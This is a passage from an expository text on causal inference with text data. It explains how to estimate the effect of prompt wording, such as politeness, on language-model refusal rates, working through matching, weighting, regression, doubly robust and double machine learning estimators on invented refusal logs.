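and the effect of changing the reader's perception has the same form with T̃ in place of T. The two effects can differ if an employee misses the courtesy or takes offence where the writer meant none.

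When the reader is a language model, it is less clear what T̃ refers to. One could ask the model whether a prompt is polite, but its answer would be a separate response and need not match whatever influences refusals. One could find an internal state that tracks politeness and alter it without changing the prompt, which would be an experiment on the model's components. In practice, an operator with a log labels each prompt using a word list, a classifier or human raters. The label then records a third party's reading of the text, which can differ from both the writer's intention and the model's response. A word list would label "Would you be so kind as to do your job for once?" as polite. It would miss the courtesy intended in "Give me the dose" by a writer whose first language expresses politeness through verb endings.

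If the model receives only the text, the writer's intention can affect the response only through the words, so telling users to be polite works by changing what they write. Pryzant and colleagues want to know the effect of politeness with all other properties of the complaint unchanged. In their diagram, politeness can be correlated with the other properties but cannot change them. Users who try to be polite, however, may also explain their reasons or soften the request itself. The effect of the instruction then includes the effects of those changes, so it will differ from the effect of a program that inserts "please".

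### Consistency and the many ways of being polite

When we write Y(1), we assume that a prompt has only one outcome when it is polite. Consistency is the condition that the outcome we observe for a prompt with T=1 is its Y(1). A drug trial meets this condition if every treated patient takes the same pill, but not if some take half the dose.

Polite prompts differ from one another much more than pills of the same drug do. Suppose that adding "please" has no effect on the refusal rate, but politely explaining why one needs the information lowers it by 8 percentage points. If half of the polite users on one service give an explanation and the rest only add "please", the average effect of politeness there is −4 points. On another service, where one in five polite users gives an explanation, it is −1.6 points. Both estimates are correct for their own logs, but an operator can't use either to predict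 the effect of a particular rewording.

There are two ways to repair the definition. The analyst can narrow the property until its remaining versions have about the same effect, for example by studying the insertion of "please" at the start of a request. Or the analyst can keep the broad property and state how often each version occurs. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* builds this second option into its definition of an intervention, which has to include a probability distribution Q over the values that the intervention imposes. If K(ω, A) is the probability of behaviour A after someone sets the prompt to the text ω, the probability of A under the intervention is

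∫ Q(dω) K(ω, A),

an average of K over the chosen texts. "Make the prompts polite" is therefore an incomplete description until one says which polite texts will appear and how often. In a log, the habits of the users determine Q.

Consistency can also fail because of how the analyst describes the rest of the text. Lin and colleagues consider consistency the hardest of their assumptions to satisfy for this reason, since any workable summary of the remaining text leaves something out. If the summary records only the topic, two polite prompts about drug doses look the same, even though one mentions a child and the model treats it differently. Y(1, "drug doses") is then not a single value. (Their estimator comes with a bound on the bias that such omissions cause.)

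### When one stated fact implies others

Changing a single number in a prompt can also change how a model fills in details the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and varied the price of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the regular price. In separate prompts, they asked the model for details the scenario didn't specify. At higher stated prices, the model gave a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a longer time until the product expired.

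Those details affect what a real shopper would do, and the simulated demand was implausible. Among about 1,000 people who answered a similar survey, the share willing to buy fell as the price rose, but in the simulation that share first rose and then fell. Gui and Toubia attribute this to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $8" can mean that somebody set the price to $8, or that the price happens to be $8. In ordinary data, a high price is a sign that the shop is expensive or that similar products cost more, and a model trained on such data may respond accordingly.

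Adding the shopper's age, income and similar characteristics to the prompt improved the simulation. But when the prompt for Coca-Cola also gave the price of a rival drink, the simulated shoppers, unlike real ones, always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and never if it cost more. Stating the rival's price in order to hold it constant had made it unnaturally prominent.

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model that the price was drawn at random. When they did this, the error in predicted purchases fell for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. However, they also changed the model's assigned role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, so some of the improvement may come from the new role.

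They call the inferred changes confounding, which is right if the aim is to learn how people respond to prices. But if the aim is to explain the model's own behaviour, nothing is confounded, because the researchers set the price in the text themselves. The inferred price of the rival product is then a mediator, meaning that the stated price affects the response partly through it. Similarly, courteous wording might make a model respond as if the writer were a professional. An operator who wants to know how wording affects refusals should count this as part of the effect, but a researcher who uses the model to predict how human staff would treat polite customers may not want to.

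### Length, language, race and harm

The definitions are harder to apply when a property is closely tied to the rest of the text. Lin and colleagues require that the property could be present or absent whatever the rest of the text is. They note that this rules out any property the rest of the text fully determines.

Nobody can lengthen a prompt, for example, without adding words that have some content. If "the rest of the text" means every word, length has no isolated effect. If it means only the request and the topic, length can vary, but padding, repetition and useful background are different versions of the same treatment and may have opposite effects. Golikov and colleagues put unrelated mathematics problems before the one they scored and kept that problem's wording the same. Accuracy on it fell for all the open-weight models they tested. But the models also had to solve the earlier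 problems, so their own working, as well as the extra prompt text, preceded their work on the last one. The result therefore shows the effect of adding earlier tasks, not of length in general. An operator considering a particular change, such as cutting quoted emails from prompts, can avoid this difficulty by estimating the effect of that change.

Translating a prompt replaces nearly every word but can keep the request and the facts the same, so the effect of language is reasonably well defined if we hold the meaning constant. However, some features do not carry over. Some languages force the writer to choose between a familiar and a formal "you", so a translation may have to add a degree of politeness that the English lacks. Conventions for writing numbers also differ, and *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that models did much worse at arithmetic when the numbers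 were in a nonstandard format. A researcher should keep the number format constant to test whether the model handles Hindi sentences worse than English ones, but let it vary as it does in Hindi speakers' prompts to test whether those speakers get worse answers.

A CV usually conveys an applicant's race to a model through cues such as a name, a school or membership of an association. Changing only the name is easy, and it shows whether the model treats otherwise identical CVs differently, which is the core of one common idea of discrimination. But race may also have affected which school the applicant attended and which jobs they were offered, and holding those constant leaves part of the disadvantage out of the comparison. One can therefore argue that the difference in outcomes between the CVs that applicants of different races actually submit is at least as important. However, that difference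 includes the effects of schools and earlier employers, so it does not show how much the model itself adds. A model could do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

Names also carry information about age and social class, so swapping names may not isolate the effect of race. If a model responds to a name as it would to lower qualifications, an auditor would probably not want to remove that response by adding more facts to the CV, because judging a person's qualifications by their name is itself a form of discrimination.

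The harmfulness of a request is the hardest of these properties to separate from the rest of the text. Replacing "dangerous" with "safe" in "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" makes the request harmless, but it also changes the question. What the user asks for largely determines whether the request is harmful, so if we count it as part of the rest of the text, there may be no isolated effect to estimate. Changing one word does keep length, tone and grammar the same, which may be enough for many purposes. We could also keep the question and change the user's stated purpose from childproofing a cupboard to hurting a neighbour, but this measures the effect of stated intent, which is only one source of harm.

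Stolfo and colleagues had the same difficulty with arithmetic, because they could not change the operation in a problem without also changing its wording. They compared the effect of changing both with the effect of changing only the wording. An operator could likewise replace harmful requests with differently worded harmful requests, then with harmless ones, and compare how often the model's decision to refuse changes. If the decision changes much more often with the harmless requests, that would suggest the model responds to the harm and not just to the phrasing, even though no edit changes the harm alone.

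## When logged text can identify an effect

A log identifies an effect if, together with stated assumptions, it determines the effect's value, so that a large enough log would give the right answer. The usual way to identify the average effect of a property is adjustment. The analyst compares prompts that have the property with prompts that lack it but have the same confounders Z, and then averages these comparisons. Adjustment needs two conditions:

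- No unmeasured confounding: among prompts with the same Z, whether a prompt has the property is unrelated to its potential outcomes.
- Overlap: every value of Z can occur both with and without the property, so 0 < P(T=1 | Z) < 1. The probability in the middle is the propensity score.

### The adjustment formula

The mean outcome if every prompt had the property follows in three steps:

E[Y(1)] = Σ P(Z=z) E[Y(1) | Z=z]
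= Σ P(Z=z) E[Y(1) | T=1, Z=z]
= Σ P(Z=z) E[Y | T=1, Z=z].

The first line splits the average by the value of Z and assumes nothing. The second uses no unmeasured confounding: if polite and plain prompts with the same Z have the same potential outcomes on average, the polite ones can stand in for all of them. This line also needs overlap, because without any polite prompts at some value of Z there is nothing to average there. The third line uses consistency to replace Y(1) with the observed outcome. The same steps give E[Y(0)], and subtracting gives the adjustment formula:

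average effect = Σ P(Z=z) (E[Y | T=1, Z=z] − E[Y | T=0, Z=z]).

In one version of the refusal example, politeness lowers refusals of sensitive requests from 40% to 30% and of ordinary ones from 2% to 1%. One prompt in five is sensitive, so the formula gives 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.8 points. That is the true average effect, although the raw difference was +8.1 points. Overlap holds because the propensity score is 0.8 for sensitive requests and 0.3 for ordinary ones.

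Suppose that every sensitive request had been polite. The log would contain no refusal rate for plain sensitive requests, so the formula could not be calculated. Statistical software would usually print an estimate anyway. A regression that assumes politeness has the same effect on both kinds of request would estimate that effect from the ordinary requests and report −1 point.

### Why the whole prompt cannot serve as Z

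A user's age or mood may influence how politely they write, but it can affect a model's response only through the text. So if the log holds the complete input, including any system prompt and earlier messages, and the analyst adjusts for all of it, there is no unmeasured confounding. Researchers who study human readers can't usually assume this. For example, an employee who answers a complaint may know the customer. Lin and colleagues note that many language datasets satisfy the assumption because their makers assigned texts to annotators at random.

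But the complete input also determines whether the prompt is polite. Every prompt that reads exactly "Could you please tell me which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" is polite, so its propensity score is 1 and there is no plain prompt with the same text to compare it with. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* calls this overlap violation apparent because it comes from adjusting for more than the confounders. People can ask about cleaning products politely or plainly, so overlap may hold if we adjust for what is requested instead of the exact text.

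The analyst therefore needs a summary B of each prompt to use in place of Z. B could be a set of topic proportions or an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky prove in *The Confounder Trap* (2026) that the adjustment formula holds with B if B keeps everything about the confounders that matters for the average outcome, and if each value of B can occur both with and without the property (overlap). They also assume consistency, and that adjusting for the confounders and B together removes all confounding. Making B more detailed makes it easier to keep the information about the confounders but harder to maintain overlap.

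Lin and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on the bias that an incomplete summary causes:

bias² ≤ σ² ν² C_Y² C_D².

Here σ² is the average squared error of predicting the outcome from the property and the summary. The overlap term ν² is the average squared weight, where a prompt's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the wording it has. C_Y and C_D are the analyst's guesses at how much the omitted text would improve the outcome prediction and the weights. A more detailed summary tends to lower σ² and raise ν². In the refusal example, with propensity scores of 0.8 and 0.3, ν² is about 5. If a more detailed summary moved every score to 0.01 or 0.99, ν² would be about 101, and the bound on the bias would be about 4.5 times as large if the other terms stayed the same.

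Lin and colleagues consider overlap a reasonable assumption in practice because no workable summary contains the whole text, but they add that high-dimensional embeddings often come close to violating it. Later experiments suggest that this problem is common. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026), embeddings from three standard models predicted almost perfectly which texts strongly expressed the feature being studied.

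### A limit on the share of comparable prompts

Neubrander and colleagues show how much such predictability limits overlap. Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when guessing the property from the summary. For any margin a between 0 and one half, the share of texts with a propensity score between a and 1 − a is at most R/a.

The proof starts from the best guess for a text with propensity score e, which is the more likely value of the property. This guess is wrong with probability e or 1 − e, whichever is smaller. If the score is between a and 1 − a, that probability is at least a. Texts with scores in this range therefore contribute at least a times their share of all texts to the overall error rate, so R is at least a times that share.

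With an error rate of 1% and a = 0.1, at most 10% of texts are comparable in this sense. In a log of 10,000 prompts, that is at most 1,000, so an estimate of the average effect over the whole log would depend on extrapolation for the other 9,000 or more. Lowering a to 0.05 raises the limit to 20%, but it also includes prompts for which one wording is about 19 times as common as the other among similar prompts in the log.

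Nobody knows R exactly, but the true error rate of any actual classifier is at least R. An operator can train a classifier on part of the log, measure its error rate on the rest and use that rate in place of R. A low rate is a clear warning, but a high one proves little because a better classifier might have found the difference.

A good summary should predict the property fairly well, because the confounders predict it too. Someone who knew only whether each request was sensitive would guess "polite" for sensitive requests and "plain" for the rest, and would be wrong 28% of the time. If a summary allows an error rate of 1%, it must contain something besides sensitivity, most likely the polite words themselves. Neubrander and colleagues propose this comparison as a way to think about summaries, and treat an error rate higher than the true confounders would give as a sign that the summary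 has missed some of them. In a real log, however, the confounders' error rate is unknown, and a summary could match it by accident if it left out some confounders and included some of the polite words.

### Masking the words that define the property

The most direct remedy is to remove the property from the text before summarising it. If a word list defines the property, the analyst can delete the listed words. For example, deleting "loved" and "hated" turns "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" into "I this book!" and "I this movie!", which still differ in subject but no longer in sentiment.

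Neubrander and colleagues prove that masking preserves overlap if the remaining text doesn't help predict the property once we know the confounders. The propensity score given the masked text is then an average of the scores given the confounders, so it stays within their range. In the refusal example, it would always lie between 0.3 and 0.8. The proof guarantees only overlap, but the masked text must also still contain the confounders, and it may not if a deleted word carried information about them.

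They tested deletion on 1,000 sets of simulated documents with 20 topics, two of which defined the property. The true effect was 0.5, and the unadjusted difference was too high by 0.110 on average. When the summary included the two defining topics, 99.98% of documents had a propensity score below 0.1 or above 0.9. Deleting those topics reduced the share to 1.7%. The table shows the average bias for three ways of using the summary.

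| Method | Bias, all topics | Bias, defining words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by the propensity score | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| Predicting the outcome | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Both combined | 0.020 | 0.009 |

Predicting the outcome did fairly well even without overlap, because the simulated outcome was a linear function of the topics and the regression was linear too. Weighting did not benefit from this match. Deletion kept its advantage when the analyst assumed the wrong number of topics, from 10 to 30. But the simulation was well suited to deletion, since the defining words never appeared in any other topic. Real words don't divide so cleanly among topics. For example, "please" also appears in "please note that I am a nurse".

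Deletion also destroys word order and context, which a language model could use to recognise confounders. Neubrander and colleagues therefore replace the listed words with a blank marker when they train a language model to produce the summary. But if polite prompts contain "please" and plain ones have nothing in its place, only the polite prompts will have a marker, which also reveals the property. The researchers avoid this by computing the final summaries from the original text, reasoning that a model trained on masked text could not have learned a shortcut from "please" to the property. This method lacks deletion's guarantee, because DistilBERT, the model they used, had already been trained on general text containing such words and may still represent them.

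A word list also narrows the question from the effect of politeness as a whole to the effect of the listed words. Suppose the operator masks "please", "thank you" and "could you", but many polite users apologise for asking too. If the summary keeps the apologies, the analyst compares prompts with equally many apologies, so the estimate excludes the effect of apologising. The operator may want this narrower estimate, particularly if the planned change is to insert "please".

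### Erasing the property from an embedding

When no list exists, the analyst can try to remove the property from the finished embedding. Feldman and colleagues predict each number in the embedding from the property and subtract the prediction, which is called residualisation. If the property is either present or absent, the prediction is essentially each group's average, so subtracting it gives both groups the same average on every number. Their other version drops the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because they found that it contained most of the information about the property.

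The main objection to erasure is that a confounder must be associated with the property, so a method that erases every trace of the property also erases that association. In the refusal example, suppose politeness has no effect, and one number in the summary is 1 for sensitive requests and 0 for others. Its average is 0.40 among polite prompts and 0.067 among the rest. After residualisation both averages are zero, so a linear regression on politeness and the new number no longer adjusts for the difference in sensitivity. The estimated effect of politeness is then the whole gap in refusals, an increase of 12.7 points, the same as without adjustment.

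Neubrander and colleagues observed this in their simulated documents when they applied LEACE, which removes every linear trace of a concept from a representation, to the full set of topics. Overlap became almost perfect, with only 0.02% of documents at extreme propensity scores. But the bias was 0.110 for all three ways of using the summary, the same as with no adjustment. Good overlap is therefore not evidence that a summary has kept the confounders.

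Feldman and colleagues prove a limit on the bias that may remain after residualisation. Their theorem assumes that some variation in the property remains after adjustment. It also assumes that, among texts with the same summary, the other features of the two groups differ by no more than a distance δ, and that the average outcome changes by at most L per unit of that distance. The bias is then at most 2Lδ, though the steps of their proof support the tighter limit Lδ. For an operator who adjusts for nothing, δ is the difference between the groups in the share of sensitive requests and L is the effect of sensitivity on refusal, so Lδ is the whole 12.7-point gap. Because δ depends on features that the analyst hasn't measured, the analyst cannot tell from a log whether it is small.

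Their simulations show substantially less bias with residualised embeddings than with raw ones, across three language models and three collections of texts. The language models replied to real texts while the researchers strengthened an internal feature, such as one for insults, to varying degrees. The researchers then compared replies in which the feature was strongest with those in which it was weakest. They generated the outcomes from the residualised embeddings, so nothing that residualisation removed could have been a confounder. They also kept only source texts with replies in both groups and weighted the replies to balance the groups, which left the subject matter largely balanced before any adjustment. These results support residualisation for experiments where confounding is already slight, but not for a log in which polite users ask about different things from other users.

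### Keeping what predicts the behaviour

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* starts from the outcome instead. It divides a text into a part that depends only on the property, a part that depends only on other features such as topic, and a part that depends on both. Adjustment requires the last two, and the analyst can discard the first. Nobody can mark these parts in a real text, but the paper proves that two numbers per text are enough:

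η(X) = (Q(0, X), Q(1, X)),

where Q(0, X) is the expected outcome for text X without the property and Q(1, X) is the expected outcome with it.

In the refusal example, η is (40%, 30%) for every sensitive request and (2%, 1%) for every ordinary one. A polite and a plain request about drug doses have the same pair, so the analyst can compare them even though their words differ. Anything that affects refusals changes η, whether or not it also predicts politeness, but information that only reveals the wording does not. In principle, this answers the objection to erasure.

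The proof assumes that the causal structure is as described, that a reader always perceives the property the writer intended, and that both values of the property are possible given the text without its property-only part. The identified effect is the average over texts that have the property, which is −4.6 points in the example. Because η is only two numbers, the analyst can estimate the propensity score given η and check whether overlap has failed, provided the estimates of η are good.

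The hard part is estimating Q. The method trains a language model with one output for texts that have the property and another for texts that lack it. To estimate Q(0, X) for a polite prompt, it uses the output trained only on plain prompts, and the result can't be checked against any observation. The method also trains the same model to predict the property, so that it doesn't discard confounders, but this can also make it encode the polite words. The paper reports that the method had much less bias than a baseline that only predicts the outcome, and that the baseline's confidence intervals almost never contained the true effect.

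Other researchers' tests have been less favourable. Neubrander and colleagues compared the method with masking on Amazon reviews of health and personal care products. The property was having positive rather than negative sentiment words, and they simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true effect. The table gives the average bias. The figures for the outcome-based method come from the version that moves extreme propensity scores to 0.1 or 0.9.

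| Simulated outcome | No adjustment | Outcome-based summary | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, weak confounding | 0.151 | 0.169 | 0.029 |
| Yes or no, strong confounding | 0.235 | 0.191 | 0.100 |
| Continuous, weak confounding | 0.606 | 0.142 | −0.043 |
| Continuous, strong confounding | 1.060 | 0.163 | −0.067 |

The outcome-based summary removed most of the bias for continuous outcomes but little or none for yes-or-no outcomes, the type that includes refusal. Only 2% to 6% of its propensity scores were between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 87% to 98% for masking. Masking still left over 40% of the bias in one setting, and the test favoured it in two ways. Neubrander and colleagues took the confounders from the text left after masking, so masking could not have removed them. They also penalised extreme propensity scores during training, which partly explains masking's high share of moderate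 scores.

Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, tested the outcome-based method on texts that people had written. Survey participants wrote political arguments, and other participants edited them to change only how humble they were. Readers' ratings of 1,830 such texts gave a reliable estimate of the effect of humility. The researchers then selected texts according to how respectful readers found them and shifted the ratings in the same direction, which made respectfulness a confounder. Weighting based on simple word counts consistently came close to the true effect. The outcome-based method missed the true effect, with results similar to the unadjusted difference. TextCause, the estimator from the complaints study by Pryzant and colleagues, also missed it, reporting almost no effect each time.

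Tierney and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to lost overlap. In each of the 100 simulated datasets, for each of six outcomes, at least one text had an estimated propensity score of exactly 0 or 1. But in the one dataset for which they report the full distribution, between 67% and 85% of the outcome-based scores lay between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on the outcome, as did 83% of the scores based on word counts. That difference seems too small to explain why one method failed and the other succeeded. The language model's summary had probably lost confounders as well, as they also suggest. Their test was hard because their definition of humility includes respect for other views, so the confounder was almost part of the property. Tierney and Volfovsky worked on both this study and the Amazon comparison, so a test by an unconnected group would be useful.

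### Selecting a few tokens

A summary can also predict the property too well because it is large. Among thousands of words, some will occur only in polite prompts by chance, and a flexible classifier will use them. Zhang and Cai (2025) address this in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* by training a selector that keeps only a few tokens from each text. They assume those tokens can contain all the confounding information.

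To avoid discarding confounders, they predict the treatment and the outcome from the selected tokens, then test whether the two sets of prediction errors are statistically dependent. A confounder missing from the selection will usually affect both sets of errors. Under their assumptions about the noise in the data, dependence shows that the selection is insufficient, but the test may miss some confounding, so independence does not prove the selection sufficient.

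In the paper's medical application, the text is a physician's note about a patient with sepsis, and the treatment is intravenous fluid, which is not part of the text. In 200 simulations, the presence of a few keywords, such as "pneumonia" and "shock", determined both the chance of treatment and the outcome, which is the situation token selection assumes. With token selection, 11% of propensity scores fell outside the range 0.03 to 0.97, compared with 29% and 31% for two existing methods. The average error of the weighted estimate was 0.70, compared with 1.19 and 1.39, and removing the independence measure raised it to 0.98. For estimates that relied only on predicting the outcome, token selection did slightly worse than one of the existing methods, with an error of 0.19 against 0.16, and removing the independence measure reduced the error.

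The method would go wrong if applied directly to politeness, because it rewards the selector for keeping tokens that predict the treatment, and the best predictor of politeness is "please". The independence measure would not detect the mistake, because if the selected tokens determine the property exactly, the prediction error for the property is always zero, and a constant is independent of everything. An operator would have to mask the polite words first and then select among the remaining tokens. That combination might work well for a log with long prompts and relatively few examples, but Zhang and Cai did not test it.

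### Properties that no summary can separate

Erasure can remove confounders that predict the property being studied. Masking avoids this problem when the property consists of identifiable words. For example, it removes "please" but keeps "drug doses", even though drug doses also predict politeness. Outcome-based summaries can in principle avoid the problem for a wider range of properties, because they don't require anyone to locate the property in the text, but they have performed unevenly in tests with known effects. Token selection is meant to keep confounders that predict the treatment, but it was designed for treatments outside the text. Residualisation does not prevent the loss of these confounders.

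No word list is complete for properties that are spread through the text, such as formality or an expert's manner of writing. The analyst could look for a change other than masking words, because the theorem about masking covers any change to the text that leaves no clue about the property beyond what the confounders reveal. For example, to study the language of a prompt, the analyst could translate every prompt into English before summarising it. This would help only if the translations did not reveal their original language through names, units or awkward phrasing.

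The effect of length is harder to identify. A detailed summary of the content largely reveals how long the prompt is, but a summary of only the topic omits the explanations and background that make long prompts different. An operator can mask quoted emails if the question is only about them, but can't mask length in general.

When the property is the harmfulness of a request, the lack of overlap is real and not only a result of how the text is summarised. If Z includes what the user is asking for, the log has no harmless prompt to compare with a harmful one, but if Z leaves it out, the analysis omits the most obvious influence on refusal. None of the four remedies can change this, because they can only restore overlap that exists once the analyst sets aside the words that express the property.

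The same can happen with an ordinary property if users' habits are uniform enough. If everyone who asks about drug doses writes politely, the log contains no plainly worded requests about drug doses, however the analyst summarises the prompts. The operator can leave out all requests about drug doses and report an effect only for the remaining prompts, or send the model plainly worded requests about drug doses and record the responses.

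## Estimating the effect by matching, regression and weighting

If a log contains both polite and plain versions of the same kinds of request, an analyst can estimate the average effect of politeness in several ways. All of them compare polite and plain prompts that have the same confounders, but they do so differently and can go wrong in different ways. We can test them on the invented log of 10,000 prompts because we know the true effects. In the no-effect log, the model refuses 40% of sensitive requests and 2% of ordinary ones, whatever the wording. In the real-effect log, polite wording lowers those rates to 30% and 1%, an average effect of −2.8 percentage points. Overall, the model still refuses polite prompts more often than plain ones, by 12.7 points in the no-effect log and 8.1 points in the real-effect log.

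### Stratifying and weighting

To stratify, the analyst applies the adjustment formula directly, finding the difference in refusal rate between polite and plain prompts within each kind of request and then averaging these differences. In the no-effect log, polite and plain prompts of the same kind have the same refusal rate, so both differences and the estimate are zero.

This works well for a single yes-or-no confounder. Twenty such confounders would have over a million possible combinations, and a log of 10,000 prompts would contain almost none of them. Weighting avoids this problem by reducing the confounders to one number per prompt, the propensity score e, which in the example is 0.8 for sensitive requests and 0.3 for ordinary ones. A polite prompt gets the weight 1/e and a plain prompt gets 1/(1 − e), so prompts with unusual wording for their kind of request count for more.

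| Group | Prompts | Weight | Weighted prompts | Weighted refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, sensitive | 1,600 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Polite, ordinary | 2,400 | 1/0.3 = 3.33 | 8,000 | 160 |
| Plain, sensitive | 400 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Plain, ordinary | 5,600 | 1/0.7 = 1.43 | 8,000 | 160 |

After weighting, each wording has 2,000 sensitive and 8,000 ordinary prompts, the same mix as the whole log. The refusal rate is 960 out of 10,000, or 9.6%, under both wordings.

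The estimate from a real log would not be exactly zero, because refusals vary by chance. The 95% confidence interval here would extend about 1.2 points to either side. Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the 400 plain sensitive prompts, each of which stands in for five. With a propensity score of 0.99, each plain prompt would stand in for a hundred, and a few chance refusals could change the result (the overlap problem).

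### Regression and matching

In outcome regression, the analyst fits a model that predicts refusal from the wording and the confounders. For every prompt, the analyst uses the model to predict the probability of refusal if the prompt were polite and if it were plain, then averages the differences. The simplest version is a linear regression with one coefficient for politeness and one for sensitivity. In the no-effect log, the coefficients are 0 for politeness and 38 points for sensitivity, which match the true values exactly.

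In the real-effect log, the same regression gives −2.4 points instead of −2.8. The effect is −10 points for sensitive requests and −1 point for ordinary ones, and the regression combines them into one coefficient. It weights each kind of request by its share of the log times e(1 − e), rather than by its share alone, which gives more weight to kinds where polite and plain wording are more evenly mixed. The weights are 0.2 × 0.16 for sensitive requests and 0.8 × 0.21 for ordinary ones. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) warn in *Long Story Short*, a paper on omitted-variable bias, that linear models can give misleading estimates when effects vary in this way. Estimating a separate politeness effect for each kind of request, then averaging the effects by share of the log, restores the estimate of −2.8.

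Matching requires no model of refusal. For each polite prompt, the analyst finds the most similar plain prompt and compares the two outcomes. Matching on sensitivity, with reuse of plain prompts allowed, gives an estimate of −4.6 points in the real-effect log. This is the average effect on the polite prompts, not on the whole log, because the analyst sought matches only for polite prompts.

Reusing plain prompts matters because there are 1,600 polite sensitive prompts and only 400 plain sensitive ones. If each plain prompt can be matched only once, 1,200 polite sensitive prompts are left without a sensitive match. Dropping them gives an estimate of −2.3 points, which is the average effect over the remaining 2,800 prompts. Matching them with ordinary prompts instead would give an estimated increase of 11.4 points in the no-effect log, almost as much as the raw difference.

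| Method | No-effect log | Real-effect log |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | +12.7 | +8.1 |
| Stratifying or weighting | 0 | −2.8 |
| Regression, one effect for all prompts | 0 | −2.4 |
| Regression, separate effects | 0 | −2.8 |
| Matching polite prompts, with reuse | 0 | −4.6 |
| Matching without reuse, dropping the rest | 0 | −2.3 |

When the log has no label for sensitivity, the analyst can match on embeddings. They mask the polite words, embed each prompt and pair each polite prompt with the plain prompt whose embedding is closest. But two prompts can have close embeddings because they share a subject, even if the model treats them differently. The closest plain neighbour of "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" might be a question about which cleaning products are best for tiles. If one in ten polite sensitive prompts were matched to an ordinary prompt, and all other matches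 were right, the estimate in the no-effect log would be an increase of 1.5 points. A person can read a sample of the pairs and notice such mistakes, which is much harder to do with the coefficients of a regression on embeddings.

### Combining predictions and weights

Outcome regression fails if the model of refusal is wrong, and weighting fails if the propensity scores are wrong. A doubly robust estimator uses both:

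estimate = average of [ĝ(1, Z) − ĝ(0, Z)] + average of [w × (Y − ĝ(T, Z))].

Here ĝ(1, Z) and ĝ(0, Z) are the predicted refusal probabilities with polite and plain wording. The weight w is 1/ê(Z) for a polite prompt and −1/(1 − ê(Z)) for a plain one, where ê is the estimated propensity score. The first average is the outcome regression. The second corrects it using the prediction errors, weighted to represent the whole log.

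The table shows what happens in the real-effect log, where the true effect is −2.8 points, when the analyst makes particular mistakes.

| Mistake | Prediction part | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.8 | 0 | −2.8 |
| Outcome model ignores sensitivity | +8.1 | −10.9 | −2.8 |
| Propensity score ignores sensitivity (0.4 for all) | −2.8 | 0 | −2.8 |
| Both ignore sensitivity | +8.1 | 0 | +8.1 |
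| Both use an inaccurate flag for sensitivity | +3.9 | 0 | +3.9 |

If only the outcome model omits sensitivity, its predictions are too low for sensitive requests and too high for ordinary ones, and the weighted errors remove the bias exactly. If only the propensity score omits sensitivity, the outcome model has no systematic errors, so the wrong weights do not bias the estimate. If both omit it, the mistake cannot be detected from the formula.

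In the last row, the log doesn't record sensitivity, only the imperfect automatic flag described earlier. Even if both models describe refusals and wording perfectly given the flag, the estimate has the wrong sign. Lin and colleagues, who use this estimator for isolated effects, prove that it is unbiased if either component is correct. In their proof, "correct" means that the component computed from the summary equals the true one for all the remaining text. Using two models therefore protects against choosing one of them badly, but not against a confounder that neither captures.

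In practice both components are usually a little wrong, but the estimator still helps because its remaining error depends on the product of their errors. In the real-effect log, the refusal rate would be 6.8% if every prompt were polite. Suppose that, for sensitive requests, the estimated propensity score is 0.75 instead of 0.8, and the outcome model predicts a refusal rate of 33% for polite prompts instead of 30%. Outcome regression alone then gives an overall rate of 7.4%, weighting alone gives 7.2%, and the combination gives 6.76%.

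### Double machine learning

With many confounders, or a long embedding in their place, the analyst needs flexible machine learning models to predict wording and refusal. Such models often fit patterns that are only chance, and the methods used to restrain them introduce bias of their own. In 2018 the economist Victor Chernozhukov and co-authors proposed double machine learning to keep these errors from spoiling the estimated effect. In its simplest form, it works like this:

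1. Split the log into several parts, called folds.
2. For each fold, use the other folds to train one model that predicts the property from the other features and another that predicts the behaviour from the same features.
3. In the fold that was left out, subtract the predictions from the actual values. The differences are called residuals.
4. Regress the behaviour residuals on the property residuals. The slope is the estimated effect.

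In the real-effect log, 80% of sensitive requests are polite, and the model refuses 32% of all sensitive requests. A polite sensitive request therefore has a politeness residual of +0.2, and the average refusal residual for these requests is −2 points. For plain sensitive requests, the residuals are −0.8 and +8 points. Both pairs give a slope of −10 points. The same calculation gives a slope of −1 point for ordinary requests. A single slope for the whole log is −2.4 points, as in the simple regression, so the analyst has to let the slope vary with the features to recover the average effect of −2.8 points.

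Separate folds matter because a flexible model can memorise the prompts it was trained on. It would then predict their wording and outcomes almost perfectly, and the near-zero residuals would contain little information about the effect. Using both sets of residuals also makes the slope insensitive to small prediction errors, for the same reason as in the doubly robust estimator.

### Causal Prompt Optimization

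*Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* presents Causal Prompt Optimization, a method that uses double machine learning to separate a prompt's effect from the difficulty of the query. The researchers ran the language model Qwen2.5-14B on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), VisEval (drawing charts from instructions) and DABench (data analysis). For MATH, they paired each of 185 queries with each of 201 prompts and scored all 37,185 answers. They also scored 20,502 answers for VisEval and 26,240 for DABench.

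An embedding model turned each query and each prompt into 768 numbers, which the researchers compressed to 40 for queries and 15 for prompts on MATH. They predicted the score and the prompt's numbers from the query's numbers, then fitted a causal forest to the residuals. A causal forest is a collection of decision trees that allows the effect of a prompt feature to differ between queries. For a new query, a language model proposes candidate prompts, and the forest estimates how much each would improve on a plain baseline instruction. The method keeps the best three, generates variants of them and repeats the process. The search takes little compute because it scores the candidates without running them.

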